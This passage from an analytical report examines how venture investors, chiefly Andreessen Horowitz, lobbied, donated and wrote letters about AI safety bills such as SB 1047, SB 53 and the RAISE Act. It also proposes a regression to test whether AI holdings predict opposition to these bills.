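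Part of the benefit came from contacts. Federal law bars former officials from representing anyone before their old unit for a year or more. That unit gave the official's new employer almost no awards during the ban, but began to once it ended. Other parts of government made awards to the employer during the ban, which suggests that general knowledge of how agencies buy things also mattered. Awards did not rise before the official was hired, as they might have if the job were a reward for past favours.

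These results concern expertise in selling to the government. A partner who knows how the Air Force buys software can improve a startup's bid without having an opinion on SB 53. Most of the officials had also worked in technology or investing, and many came from bodies that fund research, such as the Department of Energy's ARPA-E. Eliet-Doillet contrasts them with the lobbyists and procurement officers that large companies tend to hire.

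The same people could make lobbying cheaper for a VC firm, but they could do so for either side of a dispute.

### From stock-market investors to venture funds

Bertrand and colleagues ask whether an investor's politics change the companies it owns. The claim about AI safety rules is that the companies an investor owns change the investor's politics. Bertrand and colleagues also checked for this effect and found that investors' donations changed less around a purchase than companies' donations did. This is only mild evidence against the claim, because a large asset manager has little reason to change its politics over one small holding, whereas a venture fund may depend on a single company for most of its profit.

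The features in the three hypotheses also barely vary among stock-market investors. Index funds and mutual funds have no fixed closing date. They normally earn fees on the money they manage rather than a fifth of the profit, and none of their holdings is likely to return forty times its cost. A study of these investors can't show how skewed returns or a fund's deadline affects lobbying, however large the sample.

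Venture firms should have more influence over each company than the investors in Bertrand and colleagues' sample, since venture firms often own 10% or more and the average purchase in the sample was 2.4%. But most startups have little political activity to influence, and their investors are often more politically active than they are. Even among the listed companies that Bertrand and colleagues started with, fewer than one in ten had a PAC, and small companies are the least likely to have one.

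Venture capital also has no equivalent of an index fund, which must buy the shares in its index. General partners choose founders after weeks or months of conversation, and sought-after founders choose among investors. An investor who worries about AI risk may have picked Anthropic for that reason. If such investors then support safety rules, their Anthropic shares will appear to explain a view they already held when they invested.

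### A regression that would test the claim

A direct test would use one observation for each investor and bill. The outcome needs three categories: the investor publicly opposed the bill, publicly supported it, or took no public position. Lobbying spending should be a separate outcome, for the reasons given earlier. In its simplest form, the equation for opposition is

Oppose = b1 × Skew + b2 × Deadline + b3 × Other AI + b4 × Burdened + b5 × Compliant + Controls + Bill + Error,

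where Oppose is 1 if the investor publicly opposed the bill and 0 otherwise. "Bill" is a separate constant for each bill, which allows for the fact that SB 1047 was more demanding than SB 53. Researchers should run the same equation for support and for taking any position at all. They should measure the five structural variables before legislators introduce the bill, so that the fight over it cannot affect them.

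| Variable | Measure | Expected effect on opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Skew | Share of the investor's past profit that came from its best 5% of investments | Positive under the skewed-returns hypothesis |
| Deadline | Share of portfolio value in AI companies held by funds with less than three years left | Positive under the short-timelines hypothesis |
| Other AI | Share of portfolio value in AI companies that the bill would not bind | Positive if AI holdings in general drive opposition; near zero if only direct exposure matters |
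| Burdened | Share in developers that the bill would bind and that had published no safety framework | Positive under the concentrated-holdings hypothesis |
| Compliant | Share in developers that the bill would bind and that had already published one | Zero or negative if investors follow the rule's effect on their own companies |

The last two rows are the most informative to compare. If b4 and b5 are both positive and about equal, investors with large stakes in frontier developers oppose rules regardless of how well those developers already comply. If b4 is positive and b5 is negative, the size of an investor's AI stake predicts little about its opposition to rules unless we also know which developer the stake is in.

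The controls should include the investor's total assets, home state and crypto holdings. They should also include its partners' donations to each party before 2023, which predate the fight over these bills. Bertrand and colleagues' results make the control for donations essential. Given the findings on both, the controls should also include whether the investor employs former officials and whether it has publicly committed to responsible investment.

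Since venture funds are alike in structure, the sample should also include buyout funds, venture lenders, corporate investors, endowments and funds with no closing date. Researchers should start from a register of investors and then look for each one's position on AI safety rules, because starting from the signatories of public letters would leave out investors who stayed silent.

Letters from investors can still supply much of the outcome data. Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025) reproduces a letter that New York venture capitalists sent to state leaders about the RAISE Act. Press reports can add firms that hired lobbyists. For example, Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) named Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which funds very young startups.

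Studies need to treat trade associations' positions with more care. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), which keeps a searchable archive of its letters to policymakers, endorsed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation (NVCA, 2025). If researchers recorded every member as a supporter, firms with completely different portfolios would have the same outcome, which would bias the test towards finding that portfolios don't matter.

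Public opposition is probably rare, so the sample has to be large. Suppose 5% of investors with below-average exposure publicly oppose a bill and 10% of those with above-average exposure do. A study needs about 430 investors in each group, or 860 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. The structural variables are also correlated with each other. If the other variables account for half of the variation in exposure, the required sample doubles to about 1,700.

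Adding bills to the study helps only modestly, because an investor who opposed SB 1047 is likely to have opposed similar bills. If positions on four bills have a correlation of 0.7, each investor provides only as much information as about 1.3 independent observations. The study would still need about 1,300 investors.

Finding enough investors should be easier than finding out what they own. Researchers could estimate holdings from commercial records of funding rounds, for example by assuming that all the investors in a round invested equal amounts. Random errors in those estimates would usually make the effect of exposure look smaller than it is, so a weak result would not refute the hypothesis. Press reports are biased towards large gains, so using them could distort the estimates in less predictable ways.

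Even a large and accurate sample would show only that certain portfolios and positions are correlated. To show that one causes the other, researchers need something like an index addition, which changes a portfolio for reasons unrelated to its owner's politics. SpaceX's purchase of xAI in 2026 comes close, because it gave investors who had bought shares in a rocket company years earlier a stake in an AI developer. Researchers could compare changes in those investors' positions on AI bills after the merger with changes among similar investors who owned no SpaceX shares. There may be too few SpaceX investors for a precise estimate, and some may have followed Elon Musk's views on AI rather than their own financial interest.

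## Lobbying filings and election spending

The main official data on what investors spend on politics are lobbying reports, which cover attempts to persuade sitting officials, and campaign-finance records, which cover attempts to influence who holds office. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave about fourteen times as much to one AI super PAC as their firm spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

### What a federal filing contains

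When a lobbyist takes on a client, the Lobbying Disclosure Act requires a registration that names the client and the issues the lobbyist expects to raise. It must also name any affiliated organisation that contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and helps direct it. According to GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress, quarterly reports list the spending, the issues, the individual lobbyists, and the chambers and agencies they lobbied. Lobbyists must disclose certain political contributions separately.

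Each report gives one total for all issues, which lobbying firms and many other filers round to the nearest $10,000. An organisation that spends 90% of its budget on crypto and 10% on AI can therefore file the same report as one that does the reverse. Filers also choose how to describe their issues. One lobbying firm's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter includes "Educate Members on artificial intelligence" in an entry that names no bill.

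Much of what people would call lobbying never appears in the filings. The Lobbying Disclosure Act counts someone as a lobbyist only if they contact officials more than once and spend at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying, so a general partner who phones a senator twice a year does not qualify.

Anyone adding up the records can also easily count spending twice, because an organisation with its own lobbyists must include payments to outside firms in its total, and those firms report the same money as income.

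### Totals for four firms and their trade association

The best comparison covers the first half of 2025. *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out* (Alamalhodaei, 2025), published in TechCrunch, totals the lobbying spending that several venture investors and their trade association had reported by August. "a16z" is Andreessen Horowitz's nickname. The table adds later figures from watchdogs and trackers, which end at different dates. A dash means that these sources give no figure or issue, though the organisation may still have spent money.

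| Organisation | Federal lobbying | AI issues listed |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | $950,000 in 2023; $1.8m in 2024; about $3.49m in 2025, including $1.49m in the first half; $660,000 in the first quarter of 2026 | "Artificial Intelligence legislation" |
| National Venture Capital Association | $1.40m in the first half of 2025; $648,117 in the third quarter of 2025 | National AI Action Plan; CREATE AI Act; AI in healthcare |
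| General Catalyst | $500,000 in the first half of 2025 | "General issues relating to AI" |
| Sequoia | $120,000 in the first half of 2025 | – |
| Y Combinator | – | – |

The 2025 figure for Andreessen Horowitz comes from subtraction. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog critical of corporate influence on government, puts the firm's lobbying spending at $6.24 million for 2023 to 2025. Subtracting Alamalhodaei's figures for the first two years leaves $3.49 million for 2025, which implies about $2 million in the second half of that year. This assumes both sources counted the same filings in the same way. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* also reports that the firm raised its lobbying budget in 2025. The $660,000 for early 2026 is well below the $1 million a quarter implied for late 2025, so the increase may not have lasted.

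Only part of this money concerned AI. The firm's registration, listed in ProPublica's *Lobbying by AH Capital Management, L.L.C. (d/b/a Andreessen Horowitz)*, names securities, crypto and health laws before AI legislation. Alamalhodaei found that the firm added the annual defence bill to its lobbying in 2023. A *Lobbying Registration* (2026) that took effect in June names the firm as the client of a new outside lobbyist and lists only one issue, a bill on crypto markets. The totals in the table are therefore upper limits on AI lobbying, and the true figures could be much lower.

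The trade association spreads its money even more widely. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 covers twelve issue areas, starting with tax, where it lists two bills called the Carried Interest Fairness Act. Its AI entries include the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers access to computing power, and implementation of the president's AI Action Plan. The latter entry may or may not include the fight over state laws. The report does not mention SB 53, the RAISE Act or the moratorium on state rules that the association had endorsed earlier in 2025. All five lobbyists on the report work in-house for the association, according to Legis1, which tracks lobbying.

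Some trackers, including Congress.wiki, divide a filing's total evenly among its issues. If the association's $648,117 for the previous quarter covered the same twelve areas, that method would assign about $54,000 to each. Nothing in the filing supports an even split.

General Catalyst's first-quarter filing, the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2026), is vaguer, listing general issues in AI, finance, manufacturing, defence and health care but no bills. All four of its lobbyists had worked in Congress or the executive branch. The filing comes from an office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with the same street address that the Ohio Joint Legislative Ethics Committee gives for the firm.

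Y Combinator has a policy team but leaves less of a federal record. In 2023 it hired Luther Lowe, who had led Yelp's long public campaign against Google, to run its policy work, according to Axios' *Y Combinator hires Yelp veteran to lead public policy* (2023). Its lobbying against AI safety bills was in the states, Bloomberg Law reported in 2025. Y Combinator's political committee, the Little Tech PAC, is small, with about $189,000 in cash according to a July 2026 report to the Federal Election Commission.

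Large technology companies spend far more than any of these investors. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. Andreessen Horowitz spent less than that in all of 2025. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes a sharp rise in lobbying spending by the major AI companies in the same quarter, as they faced possible further regulation. Both findings fit the earlier prediction that AI companies would lobby more than their investors.

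Broader counts of AI lobbying depend on their definitions. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all those registered federally, worked on AI at least once in 2025. Its definition included data centres and self-driving vehicles, and a single mention was enough for a lobbyist to be counted. Totals by industry are also hard to interpret because, as cainhillier points out in *Feeling the Elephant*, AI lobbying could be classed under software, electronics, telecoms or venture capital.

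### Lobbying in the states

Most of the rules in dispute are state laws, and state lobbying has been cheap. The Revolving Door Project reports that Andreessen Horowitz paid a Sacramento firm, Axiom Advisors, $129,750 in 2023 and 2024 to lobby against SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz would earn that much about every four hours from a 2% annual fee on the funds it raised in the first half of 2026. The payment is good evidence that it opposed the bill, but not of how strongly.

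The firm has paid Axiom another $360,000 since 2025. According to the Revolving Door Project, part of that money went towards opposing SB 53 and three other California bills on copyright in training data, automated decisions and children's use of AI. The money also covered at least two more AI bills, so the amount spent on SB 53 is unknown.

SB 53 costs developers little, so the firm may have been more worried about later rules than about the bill itself, or may have objected to states making such rules at all. It may also have opposed SB 53 because it was already paying a lobbyist in Sacramento, so fighting one more bill cost little.

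In New York, the firm paid a lobbying company $50,000 to work on the RAISE Act, and another $20,000 in the first two months of 2026 for work on several AI bills. The Revolving Door Project notes that the governor signed a much narrower version of the act after lobbying by Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and others. The payments don't establish which lobbyist, if any, brought about the changes.

Spending through coalitions is even harder to interpret. Illinois legislators passed SB 315, a bill similar to the RAISE Act. Build American AI, an affiliate of a super PAC the firm's founders helped fund, supported it. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group the firm also backs, criticised it. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck, thought the firm was hedging, but the two groups may have had different members to satisfy. Either way, a researcher who treated each coalition's position as the firm's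 own would have to record the firm as both supporting and opposing the bill.

### Andreessen Horowitz's political contributions

In May 2026, The New York Times calculated that Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had given at least $115.5 million in federal contributions during the 2026 election cycle. Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* summarises the analysis. The Latin Times adds that this total was more than the disclosed giving of George Soros ($102.9 million), Elon Musk ($85 million) or Jeff Yass ($81.8 million).

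| Recipient | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, an AI super PAC | $50m | 43% |
| Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, and its affiliates | $47.5m | 41% |
| MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC | $12m | 10% |
| Other recipients, including the Republican National Committee | About $6m | 5% |

At least 41% of the money concerned crypto. The gifts to MAGA Inc. could relate to crypto, AI, taxes or none of these. Less than half of the total clearly concerned AI, although all of it is often quoted as AI money.

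Sources also disagree about who gave the $50 million to Leading the Future. The Revolving Door Project lists $25 million from Marc Andreessen and $50 million from the firm, which appears to total $75 million. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows only four individual gifts, totaling $50 million. The dates of the gifts support that total. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $12.5 million by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Together they gave another $25 million by April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). The New York Times total also rules out $75 million, because subtracting the gifts to Fairshake and MAGA Inc. leaves only $56 million.

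The firm's partners also gave much smaller amounts directly to candidates. Follow the Crypto, which tracks the crypto industry's donations, lists $61,600 from several partners to the campaign of Steve Scalise, the House majority leader. The gifts to Leading the Future were about 800 times as large.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to WIRED, though this seems to have included pledges. Its filings show that it and its affiliates raised $50.8 million by the end of the year, about half of it from Andreessen and Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were among the other largest donors. The network has one arm for each party. It wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules to override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

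The founders seem unlikely to get their $50 million back through carried interest. If the money lowered the chance of the severe rule in the earlier example, which would cost the owners of Anthropic and OpenAI $182 billion, by one percentage point, those owners would gain $1.82 billion on average. General partners who receive 20% of their fund's gain would break even only if the fund received about 14% of that benefit, which seems implausible for a single venture firm. With a five-point reduction, the fund would need under 3%, which is easier to believe, but few political donors can expect to have that much effect on a federal law.

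The founders may have expected broader benefits, since the firm has invested in more than 142 AI companies and is putting about 40% of its new capital in 2026 into AI. If they gave out of conviction instead, return on investment is the wrong measure of their donations.

### Public First

Public First launched some months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Like Leading the Future, it has one arm for each party, but it wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the group's donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million.

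Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First. A Reuters story that Sledge cites put one donation at $20 million in July 2026. Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit could not spend its money on elections, so the company's gifts should not count as campaign spending. The restriction may matter less in practice, because a nonprofit that can pay for staff, research and policy advertising with restricted money has more of its other money free for elections.

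Anthropic supports safeguards even though it is itself a developer that SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover. It published safety frameworks before these laws required them, so its gifts fit the hypothesis that a developer may support a rule it already meets. The gifts are equally consistent with its leaders' concern about AI risk, which they have expressed for years.

On the other side, Brockman helps run a developer subject to the same two laws. The largest donors to the two networks include leaders of companies with very similar exposure to the rules, so that exposure cannot explain the division between them.

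### The Bores race

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who co-wrote the RAISE Act. He ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, where the important contest was the Democratic primary in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

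Leading the Future defeated Bores but may have gained little on policy, because the winner, Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. The result is weak evidence that voters disliked Bores's position on AI, since they chose a candidate with a similar one. It is also weak evidence that money decides such races, since Public First spent nearly twice as much as its opponent and lost.

A super PAC can benefit from defeating one candidate if others take the defeat as a warning. Sledge compares the AI networks to Fairshake, which built a large fund to punish opponents and reward allies in both parties. On that view, the $8.1 million was meant to warn every legislator who might write the next RAISE Act. But those legislators also learned that a rival network would spend more to defend them.

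### The November results

Both networks avoided most close general-election races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and attributed this partly to public anger about data centres and jobs. WIRED reported that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Candidates in safe seats usually win with or without help, so counting winners would not measure the network's effect. Such spending can still win goodwill with people who will soon be in Congress.

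Two of the network's super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. This was the most the network spent on any competitive race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own record was not much better. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either side lost. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The results may therefore reflect anger about local construction, or a bad year for Republicans, more than any view about incident reporting or safety frameworks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

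### Why the published totals differ

Journalists and watchdogs have published totals for AI election money ranging from about $50 million to more than $500 million. Most of these totals are compatible because they cover different things.

| Total | What it counts | Date published |
|---|---|---|
| More than $180m | Gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that do not disclose donors | 29 September 2026 |
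| $50.7m | The two networks' spending in primaries | 29 October 2026 |
| $21.3m | The part of that $50.7m spent for or against Bores | 29 October 2026 |
| $79m | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats during the whole cycle | 5 November 2026 |
| $526.6m | Contributions from the crypto and AI industries combined | Running total |

The first figure comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). It is much larger than the $79 million because it counts all the money the groups took in, some of which they saved or spent on other things. Leading the Future alone finished with just over $20 million in the bank. A total for House and Senate seats would also leave out spending on salaries, state races and advertisements that mention no candidate.

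The largest figure comes from White, in *Tech Influence Watch*, who warns readers not to add contributions, PAC funds and election spending together because they are the same money at three stages. If a super PAC passes a $10 million gift to an affiliate, which then buys $10 million of advertisements, adding the three amounts could turn $10 million into $30 million.

The $79 million total, which also comes from White's tracker, is about $28 million more than Sledge's figure for the primaries. Leading the Future's general-election spending accounts for about $10 million of the difference. The rest probably came from Public First and any AI super PACs outside the two networks.

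Two smaller discrepancies are harder to resolve. Stan's figures for the Bores race add up to at least $23.1 million, but Sledge's total is $21.3 million. If Leading the Future spent $8.1 million, Sledge's total leaves $13.2 million for Public First instead of $15 million. Stan's figure is approximate, which could explain some of the gap, and the two may have counted different groups. The $4.8 million spent in South Carolina is also more than 5% of $79 million, which seems to contradict Sledge's finding on contested races. Either much of that money arrived in the last days of the campaign, or South Carolina did not count as contested under the ratings Sledge used.

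All these totals predate the reports that federal committees had to file by 3 December, which cover money raised and spent up to 23 November. Those reports could change the final cash balances and add late spending, but they are unlikely to close the gap over the Bores race, because it ended in June.

### Spending compared with AI holdings

Most venture firms that invest in AI disclose little lobbying. Sequoia owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and in April 2026 it raised about $7 billion, partly for more investments of that kind, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sequoia’s New Leaders Raise About $7 Billion for Biggest Bets* (2026). Yet it reported only $120,000 of federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, a twelfth of Andreessen Horowitz's total. Large AI investments are therefore not enough to predict how much a firm spends on lobbying.

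Size does not account for the difference either. Founders Fund raised about three-quarters as much as Andreessen Horowitz in the first half of 2026, but Alamalhodaei found that it reported little or no federal lobbying.

The fund may not need lobbyists. Alamalhodaei points out that one of its partners, Trae Stephens, helped lead the 2016 transition at the Defense Department, and that Michael Kratsios, formerly of Peter Thiel's investment firm, became the president's science adviser. Andreessen Horowitz has similar access as well as lobbyists. Andreessen sits on the president's council of science advisers, and a former partner, Sriram Krishnan, advised the White House on AI until June 2026. A former White House official told Bloomberg that the firm's chief lobbyist had a veto over AI proposals. If that is even partly true, the firm's influence has little to do with the $660,000 in lobbying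 spending it reported for the first quarter.

Sequoia may also be free-riding on Andreessen Horowitz's lobbying. If so, its AI holdings might make it just as opposed to the rule, but its opposition wouldn't appear in the filings. The spending gap between the two firms is therefore evidence against AI exposure as a predictor of spending, but much weaker evidence about which rules each firm wants defeated.

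Andreessen Horowitz accounted for 71% of the $2.11 million in lobbying spending that it, General Catalyst and Sequoia reported in the first half of 2025. Its founders' gifts to Leading the Future make it even more of an outlier in election spending. A regression of political spending on AI holdings would therefore mostly reflect this one firm, and leaving it out could completely change the result.

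## Letters and public positions on particular bills

Investors' letters and policy posts show whether an investor supports a bill and, often, which clause it dislikes. They are better evidence of positions than of motives, because an investor writing to a governor picks the reasons most likely to persuade and leaves out its own financial interests, such as carried interest.

### Objections to SB 1047

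Venture investors began to oppose SB 1047 publicly in June 2024. Y Combinator published a letter signed by more than 140 AI startup founders, according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). Some of their companies worked in healthcare and finance, as ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* noted. Six weeks later, the chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz sent Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, a fourteen-page letter that went through the bill by section number. In it, the firm said it held investments in nearly 100 AI development companies, including makers of open models, which anyone can download and modify (a16z, 2024).

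The table sets the main objections beside the text that the legislature passed at the end of August, after a last round of amendments.

| Clause | Objection | Text the legislature passed |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of fine-tuned models | Andreessen Horowitz: no minimum cost, so startups that adapt open models could face the full duties | A minimum computing cost of $10 million |
| Risk statement signed under penalty of perjury | Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz: founders could face prosecution | No perjury penalty |
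| "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Andreessen Horowitz: too vague to follow | "Reasonable care" |
| Outside audits | Andreessen Horowitz: auditors have no agreed tests, and rivals could get the reports through public-records requests | Audits still required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Y Combinator: in effect a ban on open models; Andreessen Horowitz: hackers could exploit it | Still required, for models the developer controls |
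| Penalties of 10% and then 30% of computing cost | Andreessen Horowitz: far beyond existing liability | Same maximums, but only after harm or an imminent threat |

Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reported Y Combinator's warning that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. The warning was wrong because perjury requires a wilfully false statement. Andreessen Horowitz accepted this but made the better argument that executives would be swearing to guesses about future risks and would pad the statement with every danger their lawyers could think of.

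The firm also argued that the bill was unnecessary because the law already punishes people who build biological weapons or attack computer networks. Supporters replied that punishment after a catastrophe comes too late.

The National Venture Capital Association seems to have been arguing against an old draft of the bill. In a letter of 6 August, NVCA (2024) objected that developers would have to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability. Four days earlier, Andreessen Horowitz had quoted the then-current text, which used a different standard, "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The association's opposition is therefore weak evidence that its members had studied the bill and found a clause unacceptable.

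Others objected to who was regulating, an objection that no amendment to the bill could have answered. Vinod Khosla, whose VC firm was an early investor in OpenAI, called Wiener "clueless" about AI's national security dangers, according to Founders' Daily Briefing's *Khosla attacks AI Bill Author*.

### Who supported it

Most of the startup world's support for SB 1047 came from companies rather than their investors. Notion (2024), which makes productivity software using other companies' models, told Newsom that the bill would place no new burdens on it and that it expected no indirect harm from rules on its suppliers. Imbue and Magic, two startups that train models, also backed the bill.

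Notion argued partly from self-interest. An accident caused by one AI product could destroy customers' trust in all of them, and Notion can't test the inner workings of a model it rents. If the law doesn't make the model's developer responsible for safety, the companies that build on the model have to try to make it safe with less information. A fund with a large AI portfolio also faces the risk of an industry-wide loss of trust, and Notion thought a rule was worth having to reduce that risk.

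Fortune (2024) reported that the investor Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had funded groups behind the bill. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round. Elon Musk, who controlled xAI, also supported the bill. Each man had a large personal stake in a developer that the bill would have covered, and neither had a venture fund to wind up. That fits the idea that fund structure matters more than AI holdings, but both men had warned about AI risk for years before investing in those developers.

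Most VC firms published no position on SB 1047 at all.

### The "Little Tech" argument

Andreessen Horowitz calls startups "Little Tech," in contrast to Big Tech, and nearly all its policy writing relies on the claim that AI safety rules hurt startups most.

Compliance costs are largely fixed, and AI startups are unusually badly placed to pay them. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, the investing partner Guido Appenzeller describes companies of seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a background in law. Such a company may have raised more than $100 million and spent much of it on computing, yet hiring one compliance officer would increase its headcount by a seventh. In most industries, a company that spends $100 million on a project has a legal department, but an AI startup may not, so a threshold based on a model's size or cost can catch a company with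 no capacity to comply.

Liability is a separate problem for open models. Developers that keep a model on their own servers can monitor how customers use it and cut off those who misuse it, but developers of open models can't. If the law holds them responsible for versions that strangers have altered, they can protect themselves only by not releasing their models. Startups that can't afford to train a large model from scratch would suffer, because they often build on free ones. Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, compares such liability to suing a carmaker over a crash in a car that the driver had modified. Midha was then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which had funded Mistral, one of the open developers he praises.

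Compliance costs multiply when states pass different laws. Suppose that ten states do so, and that complying with each law costs any company $300,000 a year. Every company would then pay $3 million a year, which is 15% of the funding of a startup that has raised $20 million, but 0.015% of the revenue of a company that brings in $20 billion. As a16z points out, changing a product for a new state law also takes engineers away from building it, and a startup has few to spare.

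### Thresholds and the replies to them

All of this depends on the law applying to startups, and SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt nearly all of them. Exempt startups bear no direct costs from such laws, however many are passed.

Andreessen Horowitz argued that SB 1047's $100 million threshold was lower than it looked, because several startups it had funded had raised well over that amount. But the threshold covered only the computing cost of a single model, while a startup's funding also pays for staff, data, failed experiments and rent. The threshold looks higher still on the firm's own later estimate, in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025), that as much as 90% of a model's true cost comes before the final training run. On that estimate, a company could spend up to $1 billion developing a model whose final run cost $100 million.

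They have a stronger point about models with several developers. Suppose one developer spends $40 million training a model and another spends $10 million improving it. A law based on training cost has to specify whether the second developer's figure is $10 million or $50 million, and the second developer may be unable to find out what the first one spent. SB 1047 partly addressed this by setting a separate threshold for fine-tuning.

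Investors also reply that a fixed threshold becomes stricter as technology improves. "If you pass a law today with any number, it's just a time bomb," Appenzeller says. By his figures, a widely used Nvidia chip performs about four quadrillion operations a second. At that speed, one chip would need almost 800 years to reach 10^26 operations, and 10,000 chips would need about a month. He says chips became a thousand times faster over the past decade. If that happened again, a single chip could reach 10^26 operations in under ten months.

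This reply works better against SB 53 than against SB 1047, even though SB 53 is milder. SB 1047 also required a model to cost more than $100 million, which remains a large sum however fast chips become. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no minimum cost, so a small company could one day train a model above 10^26 operations cheaply and have to publish a report with it. The heavier duties would still apply only if the company had more than $500 million in revenue.

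Successful startups will also cross SB 53's revenue threshold, some of them quickly. Andreessen Horowitz cites a company with few employees that reached $500 million in annual "run rate" within about 15 months. Run rate projects recent revenue over a year, usually by multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve, whereas SB 53 counts actual revenue from the previous year. If this company's monthly revenue had grown steadily from zero, it would have taken in about $310 million over those 15 months, so it would have had extra time to prepare. The law would not have covered it at all unless it trained a frontier model.

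In a Lawfare podcast, Matt Perault, Andreessen Horowitz's head of AI policy, agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that a startup near a threshold might avoid growing. That worry is sensible for a rule with heavy duties and a threshold of a few million dollars, but it is hard to believe for SB 53. If the extra duties cost $5 million a year, a company at the bill's $500 million revenue threshold would be giving up growth to save 1% of its revenue.

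Finally, rules on a startup's suppliers can hurt the startup itself. Andreessen Horowitz warned that if California's attorney general won an order to shut down a model, every startup that relied on it might suddenly lose access. SB 1047 could have led to such a loss, whereas SB 53 would at most slightly raise what startups pay for access.

The reply about successful startups resembles the skewed-returns argument, but investors frame it in terms of competition. Perault says startups should be able to compete at the frontier, which a general partner hoping for one enormous winner would also want.

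Direct exposure to the rules explains less. Y Combinator took a position even though the healthcare and finance startups that signed its letter were far below the thresholds. These startups may have feared that the rules would hurt open models or would apply to them once they grew. But Notion, which had the same kind of business, came to the opposite conclusion.

### Whether amendments changed anyone's mind

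SB 1047 originally covered models based on computing power alone. In June 2024, Wiener added the $100 million minimum, which should have reassured people worried about startups. Midha replied that the amendment had "the same fundamental flaws" because the bill still regulated models instead of their misuse, and he wanted "zero liability at the model layer". An investor with that view will oppose any developer liability at any threshold.

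The August amendments went further, removing the perjury penalty and a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and making the other changes in the table. Wiener told KQED that he made the amendments largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom. NVCA had listed possible imprisonment among its complaints in August. The amendments removed that argument, but on 12 September NVCA (2024) still asked Newsom for a veto. Its letter cited uncertainty, compliance costs, liability and the need for national consistency, but discussed no particular clause.

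Anthropic told Wiener in July that it could not support the bill without specific changes. After he made several of them, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

SB 53 is a better test because it came close to what one investor had asked for. In May 2025, Appenzeller and Perault urged legislators to replace thresholds based on computing or training cost with thresholds based on revenue. Before passing SB 53 in September, California's legislators amended it so that only companies above a revenue threshold had to give detailed safety reports, according to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*. They also kept the computing threshold.

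Andreessen Horowitz took a more polite tone on SB 53. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, praised "thoughtful provisions that account for the distinct needs of startups". But McCune still objected that the law regulated how companies develop AI. He told Reuters, in remarks reproduced by Industry Insider — California, that the biggest danger was the precedent, which could lead to "50 compliance regimes". The firm's lawyers added that state AI bills like California's risked breaching constitutional limits on regulating interstate commerce.

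The firm had never promised to accept a $500 million revenue threshold. Appenzeller and Perault called a $5 million threshold in a Colorado proposal too low, and suggested as possible models a Texas proposal with a $100 billion revenue threshold and a federal competition bill with a $550 billion cutoff. A $100 billion revenue threshold would go well beyond protecting seven-person startups. In 2025, it would have exempted both OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the main companies a frontier safety law would be written for.

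AI developers changed their positions more than investors did between SB 1047 and SB 53. OpenAI and Meta had opposed SB 1047. Lima-Strong reports that Meta called SB 53 "a positive step" and that OpenAI was pleased with the bill's path towards federal rules, although neither championed it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Trade groups that include some of these companies still asked for a veto.

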